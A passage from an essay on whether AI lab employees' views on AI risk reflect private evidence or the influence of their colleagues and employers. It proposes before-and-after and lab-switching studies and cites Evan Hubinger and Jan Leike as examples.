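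Even that would not prove bias, because each lab has private evidence about its own models. The two researchers might both have reasoned well from different test results. If so, the gap between their views should shrink once the labs publish those results or the researchers can share them with each other. A gap that remained after full disclosure would look much more like the influence of colleagues, money or perhaps the different AI models that each lab's staff consult.

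Existing surveys that break down responses by employer can't provide this test because they didn't cover the same people before and after they were hired. An employer may also have no single position for a new employee to move towards. At Anthropic, for example, Evan Hubinger sounds noticeably more worried than Jan Leike. A study would have to record what each new employee's team believed when she arrived, and whether she chose that team because she already agreed with it.

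Researchers who move between labs would be especially informative. If a researcher became less worried at one lab and more worried at the next, and each time ended up close to her new colleagues' views, inside knowledge would be a less convincing explanation for the changes, because she would still remember what she had learned at the first lab. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is a weak test, because both employers liked the research plan he brought with him.
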